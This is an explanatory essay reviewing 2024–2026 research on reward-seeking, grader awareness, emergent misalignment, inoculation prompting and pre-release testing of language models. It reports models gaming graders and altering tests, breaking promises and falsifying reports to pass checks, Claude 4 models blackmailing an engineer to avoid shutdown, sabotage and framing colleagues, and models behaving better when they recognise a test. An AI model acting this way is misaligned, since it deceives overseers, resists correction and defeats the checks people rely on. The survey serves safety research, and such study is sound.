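Researchers at Anthropic tested reward tampering directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024). They trained Claude on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it the chance to change its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner puts the number at 8 and considers the result just what his essay predicted.

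The result counts against the idea that any model trained on reward will take control of its reward at the first opportunity. But a rare action can still matter if training continues. At a rate of 8 in 33,000, another 10,000 episodes would have about a 91% chance of including at least one case of tampering. An algorithm that trained the model on the altered reward would then reinforce the tampering, as with the robot that happens to press its button. The model was also far less capable than 2026 models. The experiment covers only tampering, as Turner notes, and a model could choose every action for the sake of reward without altering the reward function.

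### Models that think about their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several 2026 reports of models reasoning about their graders without special prompting. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and fitted their answers to it. Claude Mythos Preview obtained answers it wasn't authorised to see, then considered how its result would look to anyone who checked. The independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

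Some of this reasoning never appears in writing. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that the network's representations of easily exploited environments differed from those of other environments, and the difference grew during training. When they suppressed the network's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

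The experiment on Fable 5 is the most informative of these because it shows that the representation helped the model earn reward and wasn't just a by-product. But a representation of the grader could help by giving the model useful information about the task, even if reward isn't the model's goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's findings as evidence that models are aware of graders, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

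OpenAI now reports on *verbalised metagaming*, its term for a model reasoning in its chain of thought about things like how it will be graded or rewarded. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its system card for GPT-6 Astra to add that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. This caution seems right for written reasoning in particular, since a model that writes less about graders may be thinking about them just as much.

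Researchers can also state in the prompt what the grader rewards. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tests, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even ones. A version of o3 from late in training returned 4 to satisfy the grader. They chose this example because it is striking, but the model may have taken the block to be part of its instructions. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similarly minimal test, in which experimenters can tell the model that it is taking a reward hacking test, that taking the reward would be misaligned, and that they don't want it to do so. Even then, the results are hard to interpret, because they partly measure which reading of the situation a model is biased towards.

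### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), wanted a measurement that didn't depend on what a model writes or what its prompt contains. They reasoned that if a model acts as it does because of what it believes its grader rewards, changing that belief should change its behaviour.

Researchers change a model's belief about what the grader rewards by training the model further on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if the new belief were true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because the model could then just copy that AI.

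Most of the beliefs are about programming style: whether to build a list in a single expression or a loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether a program should handle errors gracefully or stop at once. These choices rarely matter to anyone, so a model has little reason to prefer one except to please somebody.

An early version of the experiment failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law that required single-expression lists. The model started writing lists that way, and its reasoning showed that it had concluded the leadership would want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that learns that graders like a certain style might adopt it because it assumes users like it too, which would be good behaviour.

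So the researchers made the grader disagree with somebody. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers style *f* and, say, users prefer the opposite. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is how often a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader prefers } f)-R(\text{users prefer } f)$$

If the first copy builds lists in a single expression 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, split equally between the two parties. The grader is also compared with OpenAI's leadership, which represents the developers, and with European law, which is a control because it has little relevance to how a model writes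 code.

### Testing the method on known aims

To test whether the gap measures what it is supposed to, Højmark and colleagues built three models with known aims. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version favored the party it was trained to please. For instance, when building lists, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favor of the grader over users.

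The method did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users on every set of tasks. That is plausible, but it relies on knowing which preference the version was trained to have, and with an unfamiliar model nobody could tell a weak preference from a bad measurement.

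They also had an independent test. Redwood Research had separately trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, on programming tasks that rewarded any solution the tests accepted, and both had learned to alter the tests. When Højmark and colleagues measured how the models built lists in short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was much larger in the models that had learned to cheat:

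| Model | Before learning to cheat | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents didn't mention altering tests, and the cheating had nothing to do with how to build a list. Learning only how to cheat would not explain the model's change in style. So this training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something more general about satisfying graders, which is evidence against the view that cheating is always just a collection of habits.

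The effect on Kimi was much weaker, and on one set of tasks there was no clear effect. Redwood Research already had the impression that Kimi absorbed the training less. Models from different families may respond differently to the same rewards. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, reports that Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for exploits. The gpt-oss models carried the habit from one problem to another much more readily. A result about gpt-oss-120b may therefore not hold for other models.

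### Four snapshots of o3

The most important results come from o3. OpenAI had saved copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues took four of these checkpoints, from early to late in that stage. They trained 36 copies of each, to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

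On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. In all three cases, the researchers estimated an almost 100% probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so o3 wasn't simply becoming more responsive to anybody's preferences. We would expect this pattern from the equations in *Physics of RL* if reasoning about reward helps with many different tasks.

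The average combines results that differ by type of task. The growth was clear on short programming tasks, but on a set of tasks that combined programming with ethical dilemmas, there was only a 17% probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown. On a set of more realistic, multi-step exercises, the evidence for growth was weak for all three opponents. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The model may seek reward less in these settings, or it may fail to recall the documents.

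The researchers also checked whether the later checkpoints were just better at learning from the documents. All four checkpoints could recall what the grader preferred when asked directly. But while working on tasks, the last checkpoint mentioned the documents more often than the first, even when its reasoning was no longer than the first's. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled somebody's preference. The probability that the gap still grew was at least 99.7%. This is reassuring, but it rests on few answers, because on ten of the 14 sets the filter kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's answers.

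When the models recalled a preference, it was nearly always the grader's. In one example, the last checkpoint recalled that graders liked single quotes, used them, and never mentioned that the leadership wanted double quotes. This is a weaker form of reward-seeking than weighing both preferences and choosing the grader's, because the model might have obeyed the leadership if it had recalled what they wanted. But a model that always recalls the grader's preference first will usually follow it, even if it would choose differently on reflection.

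### A broken promise

Because quotation marks are harmless, Højmark and colleagues ran a further experiment on honesty. A model has to edit a file to finish a programming task. To get the necessary access, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the editing tool. It can then either admit that it can't do the task or break its promise and finish it.

One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. This is how often they broke the promise:

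| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise, compared with the opposite belief. It multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a company's reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

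The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, as if it had already assumed this. The documents therefore did not teach it to lie. When it learned instead that the grader rewards honesty, it became honest, even though its documents also described leaders who wanted the task finished. So the same model could look trustworthy or untrustworthy in a test of honesty, depending on what it expected the test to reward.

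In one case, the late checkpoint's reasoning cited the leadership's view that breaking a commitment is a serious failure. It also noted that the grader ran tests, which would fail if the model kept its word. The model then made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it is so explicit, but it shows that the model can sometimes consider both preferences and still follow the grader's.

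OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, so these figures don't describe the model that people used. People disagree about how much the training changed o3's behaviour. One participant in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* accepts that it may have stopped most of the cheating for the right reasons, but says that some of the improvement came from o3 learning to recognise alignment tests, and that the released model still cheated at times.

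### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues also tried a much easier version of the experiment, stating the grader's preference in the prompt. Both the early and the late checkpoint usually followed that preference, but the late one did so no more often than the early one, and in many cases less often. Five other tests of this kind showed no consistent direction. A later model, GPT-5.5, followed the grader's preference in one version of the test, but adding one line to the prompt that hinted at a hidden purpose made it lean slightly against that preference.

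Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompts are a bad way to compare models. A capable model may recognize that the conflict is staged and reason about what the experimenters want to see. The late checkpoint did this more than the early one. It was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink any gap between the two.

This explanation is reasonable, but it isn't the only one. The researchers distrust the prompts partly because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and they trust the documents partly because the documents gave the expected result. The prompts had also passed a test in which the researchers instructed a model to please one party above all and could correctly identify that party from its responses to the prompts. If a method can pass that kind of test and still fail to rank real checkpoints, the documents' success with artificial models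 is less conclusive than it looks. The result from Redwood Research's models is stronger evidence for the documents, because those models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

The experiments have other limits. The researchers had to revise their method many times before it worked reliably, so finding no gap in a new model wouldn't show that it has no interest in its grader. Training a model on the documents also changes it slightly, so the model they test isn't quite the one they want to know about. More capable models might realise that somebody had planted the beliefs. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers and found only one in which a model considered this possibility, but a model could have doubts without writing them down. The evidence of growth over time comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks.

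Even with these reservations, the experiments make it hard to argue that models learn only isolated tricks. At least some models act on beliefs about what their graders want, and this tendency became stronger over one real training run and in models that learned to cheat.

### What would show that reward is the goal?

None of this meets Turner's conditions. The late checkpoint's 87% is above his threshold of 70%, and the behavior developed through ordinary reinforcement learning. But breaking the promise was a way to finish the task, so the model never had to choose between the task and the reward. It also didn't try to influence the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" more broadly than many writers do. They include trying to please a grader in a test or a monitor after deployment, and neither has to involve the number that a learning algorithm receives.

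They also say that their measure doesn't separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. The late checkpoint may value the grader's approval for its own sake. It may want approval so that developers won't change some other goal it has. Or it may want to do the task but have wrongly learned that "doing the task" means doing whatever the grader accepts. In all three cases, it would break the promise when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and keep the promise when it believed the opposite.

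Changing what a grader rewards can show that a model follows the reward, but not why, just as moving a rat's food from one lever to another shows only that the rat follows the food. Researchers could learn more from a devaluation test, which might involve training the model on documents saying that nobody uses a particular grader's scores any more, for training or anything else. A model that sought approval to avoid being modified would then have no reason to please that grader. A model that valued approval for its own sake would keep trying to please it, but so might a model that pleased graders out of habit.

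## How designers' other choices affect the goals that form

Developers who want an honest model can write that goal down, but they still have to choose a training process that will produce it. That process includes the reward, the text the model learns from first, the character they teach it, the instructions in each task and the range of tasks. After training, they have to check which goals the model learned. The o3 checkpoints that broke their promises were taken before the model's safety training, so they don't show how much the choices other than reward could have changed the model's behavior.

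### What a model reads before any reward

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models (6.9 billion weights each) on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding invented documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave more in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

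Here the designers changed a model's tendencies just by choosing the text it was trained on. This choice can also affect how reward shapes the model later, because it helps determine which motives are already common when reinforcement learning begins.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests one reason the effect lasts. A *persona vector* is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding the vector to the network's activity while it runs. The paper reports that vectors from early in pretraining still control the same traits in the finished model. Later training therefore seems to strengthen or weaken existing traits rather than build new ones.

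### A character chosen from many

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic develop this idea into a general account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their account, a network learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. An AI system's goals would then largely be the Assistant's goals, and the raw material for those goals would come from human writing.

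Some odd behaviour fits this well. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In a test of Claude Opus 4, researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. No developer would have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. The test is weak evidence about what Claude wants, because the researchers supplied the idea that it had a secret goal and the model only filled in what the goal was.

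The account also predicts how a model will generalise from its training. For each training example, it asks what sort of character would respond that way. Suppose the only candidates are a helper and a saboteur, and the training example is some computer code with a security flaw. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{saboteur}\mid\text{flawed code})}{P(\text{helper}\mid\text{flawed code})}=\frac{P(\text{flawed code}\mid\text{saboteur})}{P(\text{flawed code}\mid\text{helper})}\times\frac{P(\text{saboteur})}{P(\text{helper})}$$

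Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a saboteur start at 1 to 99. If nobody asked for flawed code, a saboteur might write it 90% of the time and a helper 1% of the time. One example of such code multiplies the odds by 90, which raises the probability of a saboteur from 1% to about 48%. But if the user asked for flawed code to show to a class, a saboteur and a helper would both write it, so the probability stays at 1%.

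In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then produced statements about wanting to harm humans. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, the models passed the same tests for misalignment. Another team found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

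Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. The network might be a neutral simulator, with all the goals belonging to the Assistant character it simulates. Or it might have its own goals and play the Assistant because that serves them. Designers could then teach a perfect character and still not know what the system would do.

### People who dislike spreadsheets

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether an assistant picks up traits from fictional humans. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another with spreadsheets or with an emotional problem. The helper always gives good advice and never mentions liking or disliking the work, but the narration hints at these feelings, for example by describing how a helper's fingers pause over the keys when a spreadsheet comes up. The researchers then asked the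 model to choose between tasks.

| Stories in training | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Helper shows no preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The model therefore acquired a preference that nobody had stated or rewarded, and which extended to tasks that weren't in the stories. Choosing a task when asked is a fairly minimal kind of goal, though, and the researchers didn't test whether the model would make an extra effort to avoid spreadsheets.

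In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, 100 of which featured a helper who gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

The assistant learns most from characters who resemble it. When polite helpers in the stories had one verbal quirk and dismissive characters had another, it picked up the polite helpers' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. It also copied helpers with mugs and sweatshirts from elite universities more than twice as often as helpers from other universities, although no developer had intended it to identify with elite universities.

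These results support the idea that assistants absorb motives from human text, but they don't fit the persona selection model neatly. The model was writing stories about other people, and writing about a character who hates spreadsheets isn't evidence that the author hates them. *Story Imprinting* suggests a simpler mechanism, in which the network carries a pattern from one situation to another when its internal states in the two are similar enough. Either way, designers would find it hard to list every character in the training text who resembles their assistant. However, the experiments used concentrated doses of artificial stories, and in one version the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed in ordinary pretraining text.

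### Written principles

Anthropic's constitution describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Marks and colleagues see it partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for the network to draw on, since few AIs in fiction are comfortable with being turned off. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic uses the constitution in training. Anthropic first trains a model on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it. It then trains the model on example conversations in which the assistant answers hard questions as the constitution recommends, followed by reinforcement learning on varied tasks. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, and has trained models on reasoning that refers to it.

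Anthropic needed to fix a failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. One model acknowledged in its reasoning that its plan could count as blackmail, but went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from serving its assigned goal. It evidently knew the relevant principle, but that wasn't enough to prevent the blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some reward had encouraged this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chat, while the dilemmas involved an AI acting on its own with software tools. They think that, without relevant training, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. Consistent with this explanation, Claude misbehaved much more often when the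 AI in one of the scenarios had a name other than Claude.

They then compared several sets of example conversations by training Claude Sonnet 4 on each and measuring how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Misaligned choices |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
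| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

In the second and third rows the assistant does the right thing every time, so most of the improvement came from the reasons. The last row is the most impressive, because the AI in those conversations only gives advice and never faces a dilemma itself. That set was about 28 times smaller than the set in the row above. As a final step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

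This is good evidence that explaining a behaviour generalises better than demonstrating it. The evidence that explaining also generalises better than *rewarding* is less direct, because the models in the table learned by copying examples. Kutasov and colleagues say they have seen similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they don't report a comparison between giving reasons and using reward alone.

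Documents can also change what a model learns from a given set of examples. Researchers at Anthropic trained two models to have the same preferences among cheeses. They first gave each model documents explaining these preferences, which one set attributed to a belief in affordable goods and the other to pro-American values. After identical training on cheese, each model generalised to the value in its own documents. The cheese examples fit many possible values, just as the reward in CoinRun fits many possible goals, but here the designers could use documents to choose a value in advance.

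### Do the principles survive later training?

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But in March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of similar documents often faded with further training and didn't extend to more realistic tests. The two findings may be compatible, because Anthropic's test used reinforcement learning tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the reward and the documents encouraged the same behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

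In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could counteract the effects of later training. They gave Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, about 56,000 invented documents presenting cheating on tests as good because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed convinced, defending this view in debates and approving of its own cheating. They then trained it on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, to see whether the new belief would keep the cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour. Instead, the model became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents.

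The same method worked when the researchers tried to create a link instead of breaking one. They gave the model documents saying that AIs that cheat on tests judge actions purely by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it gave more answers based on consequences to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new association fairly easily, but that a few hundred million words can't undo one that the model learned from vastly more pretraining text. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a company can afford far more documents. But their result suggests that asking a model about its values may not be a reliable way to check them.

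Values from earlier training can also persist against later reward, as the first goals of Brown and Young's maze agents often did.

### The same reward under different instructions

Experiments on cheating provide the clearest evidence that reward alone doesn't determine what a model becomes. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the results of training models on programming tasks that came from the company's real training and were open to cheating. The models' prompts, or documents given to them beforehand, described the available cheats. For example, a program could exit before any test ran, or produce an object that counted as equal to whatever answer the test expected.

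Nothing in these tasks rewarded lying to developers or helping criminals. Yet *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which summarises the experiment, reports that the models that learned to cheat showed misalignment on every test the researchers gave them. They cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged work and pretended to share their developers' values.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training but also told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still learned to cheat and got the same reward for it, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for bullying. In the earlier calculation, a helper with permission to cheat is about as likely to cheat as a saboteur is, so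 cheating is no longer evidence that the Assistant is a saboteur.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest program would fail. One version of their extra instruction ended with "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". By the end of training, models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. The ones trained without the instruction also became more willing to deceive users, to blackmail someone who threatened to expose them, and to frame a colleague, while the ones trained with it scored much like models that had never learned to cheat.

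In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used four other models, all with published weights, from the Olmo and gpt-oss families. The models usually learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour varied a great deal. In one test, an AI could expand its own trading programme by fabricating a legal violation by a human colleague. One Olmo model did this 65% of the time, yet it gave misaligned answers to only 5.5% of a set of direct questions about alignment.

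Inoculation didn't clearly help in their experiment, and some of the worst scores came from models given inoculating instructions. But the researchers tested only one small model, with one run per instruction. They also used a setting that they later suspected had reduced the wider misbehaviour, which would have left less for inoculation to prevent. They suggest that these models may also have a weaker idea of themselves than Claude does, or may not see cheating as wrong. If so, cheating wouldn't teach them much about their own character. This explanation fits the persona selection model, but nobody has tested the explanation.

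*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Anthropic risk reports that describe using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so at least one company trusts the technique enough to use it on its main models.

### Where inoculation leaks

An inoculated model has still been trained on the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to make the behaviour return. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Each of the 90 questions requested an answer in an unusual format. When the researchers later asked the model its name and requested the same format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

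They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time. When the researchers put it back, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also gave the name when told to be funny while roleplaying, or even when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. Apparently these models had learned to respond more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning.

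These models copied other systems' answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own. To get closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. With the original instruction present, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. Harmless instructions with similar wording no longer had any effect. Inoculation in real training therefore probably leaks less than the Hitler experiment suggests, but it may still leak.

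The leaks raise doubts about why inoculation works. One explanation, based on character, is that permission changes what cheating means. A more mundane one is that the model associates what it learns with the prompt used in training, and does less of it when that prompt is absent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a 2026 study by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to this association, because any fixed prompt during training produces some of the effect. If this second explanation is right, the bad behaviour is still there and designers have only made it harder to trigger.

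Researchers have tried several improvements:

- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes marking risky text with a special "quarantine" symbol. Nearby cues, such as telling the model it was in quarantine mode, still brought the bad behaviour back.
- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that inoculation can also stop a model from learning the good behaviour in the same examples. Adding a few clean examples, which show the good behaviour without the bad in other contexts, reduced both problems.
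- *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a set of extra weights that produce the bad trait during training. The basic version suppressed the bad trait strongly but kept less of the good one.

### The range of tasks

Anthropic's experience with blackmail by AI models shows that safety training on one kind of task may not carry over to another. As a simple remedy, Kutasov and colleagues added longer, more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools to chat tasks in which users make harmful requests. The tools weren't useful for the tasks, and the users' requests stayed the same. Even so, the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, by a small but significant amount.

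Adding tool use to training has an effect similar to that of moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, as researchers did. When training includes only chats, the goals "behave well in chats" and "behave well" earn the same reward. Adding tools makes their rewards differ slightly. Companies are also adding many new tasks to make their models more capable, so a set of safety tasks varied enough for one model may be too narrow for the next.

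Designers can also try to remove opportunities to cheat before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes software-repair tasks that had this problem. In early versions, the model sometimes downloaded a finished repair from the internet. The developers used a "hack agent" to search the tasks for weaknesses, fixed what it found, and repeated the process until the agent could no longer cheat on any of them. A model that improves during training may still find cheats that the hack agent missed.

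### Testing, retraining and release

Companies test a model before they release it, and if they dislike the results they can change the training and try again. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this as a second kind of selection, on top of reward, and a model has to pass both to be released. A model that cheats whenever cheating earns more reward may do very well in training and then fail a test that played no part in the reward.

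How much testing helps depends on what the company does with a model that fails. Suppose 20 of 100 possible models have a bad goal, and a test catches 16 of those 20 while passing all the good ones. If the company discards the failures, 4 of the remaining 84 are bad, or about 5%. If it instead trains the 16 failures on the test until they pass, and this changes only how they behave on the test, all 100 pass, 20% are still bad, and the test can no longer detect them.

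Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic, which trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on invented dilemmas similar to the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues now look for the cause of a failure, try remedies that don't resemble the test, and use the test only to check whether the remedies worked.

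A misaligned model can also pass a test that doesn't contain the trigger for its misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when they asked it to write its answers inside Python code. Training a model on good conversations after the insecure code reduced misaligned answers much further, but they were still more common in the code format than in ordinary chat.

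Recognising a test can have a similar effect. Golechha and colleagues told one of their cheating models that it was being evaluated, and this reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically did. They aren't confident in the result, because the differences were small and they tried it on only two models. Still, a company that wants to know what its training has produced should test its models with prompts that look like the training tasks and contain as few signs of a test as possible.
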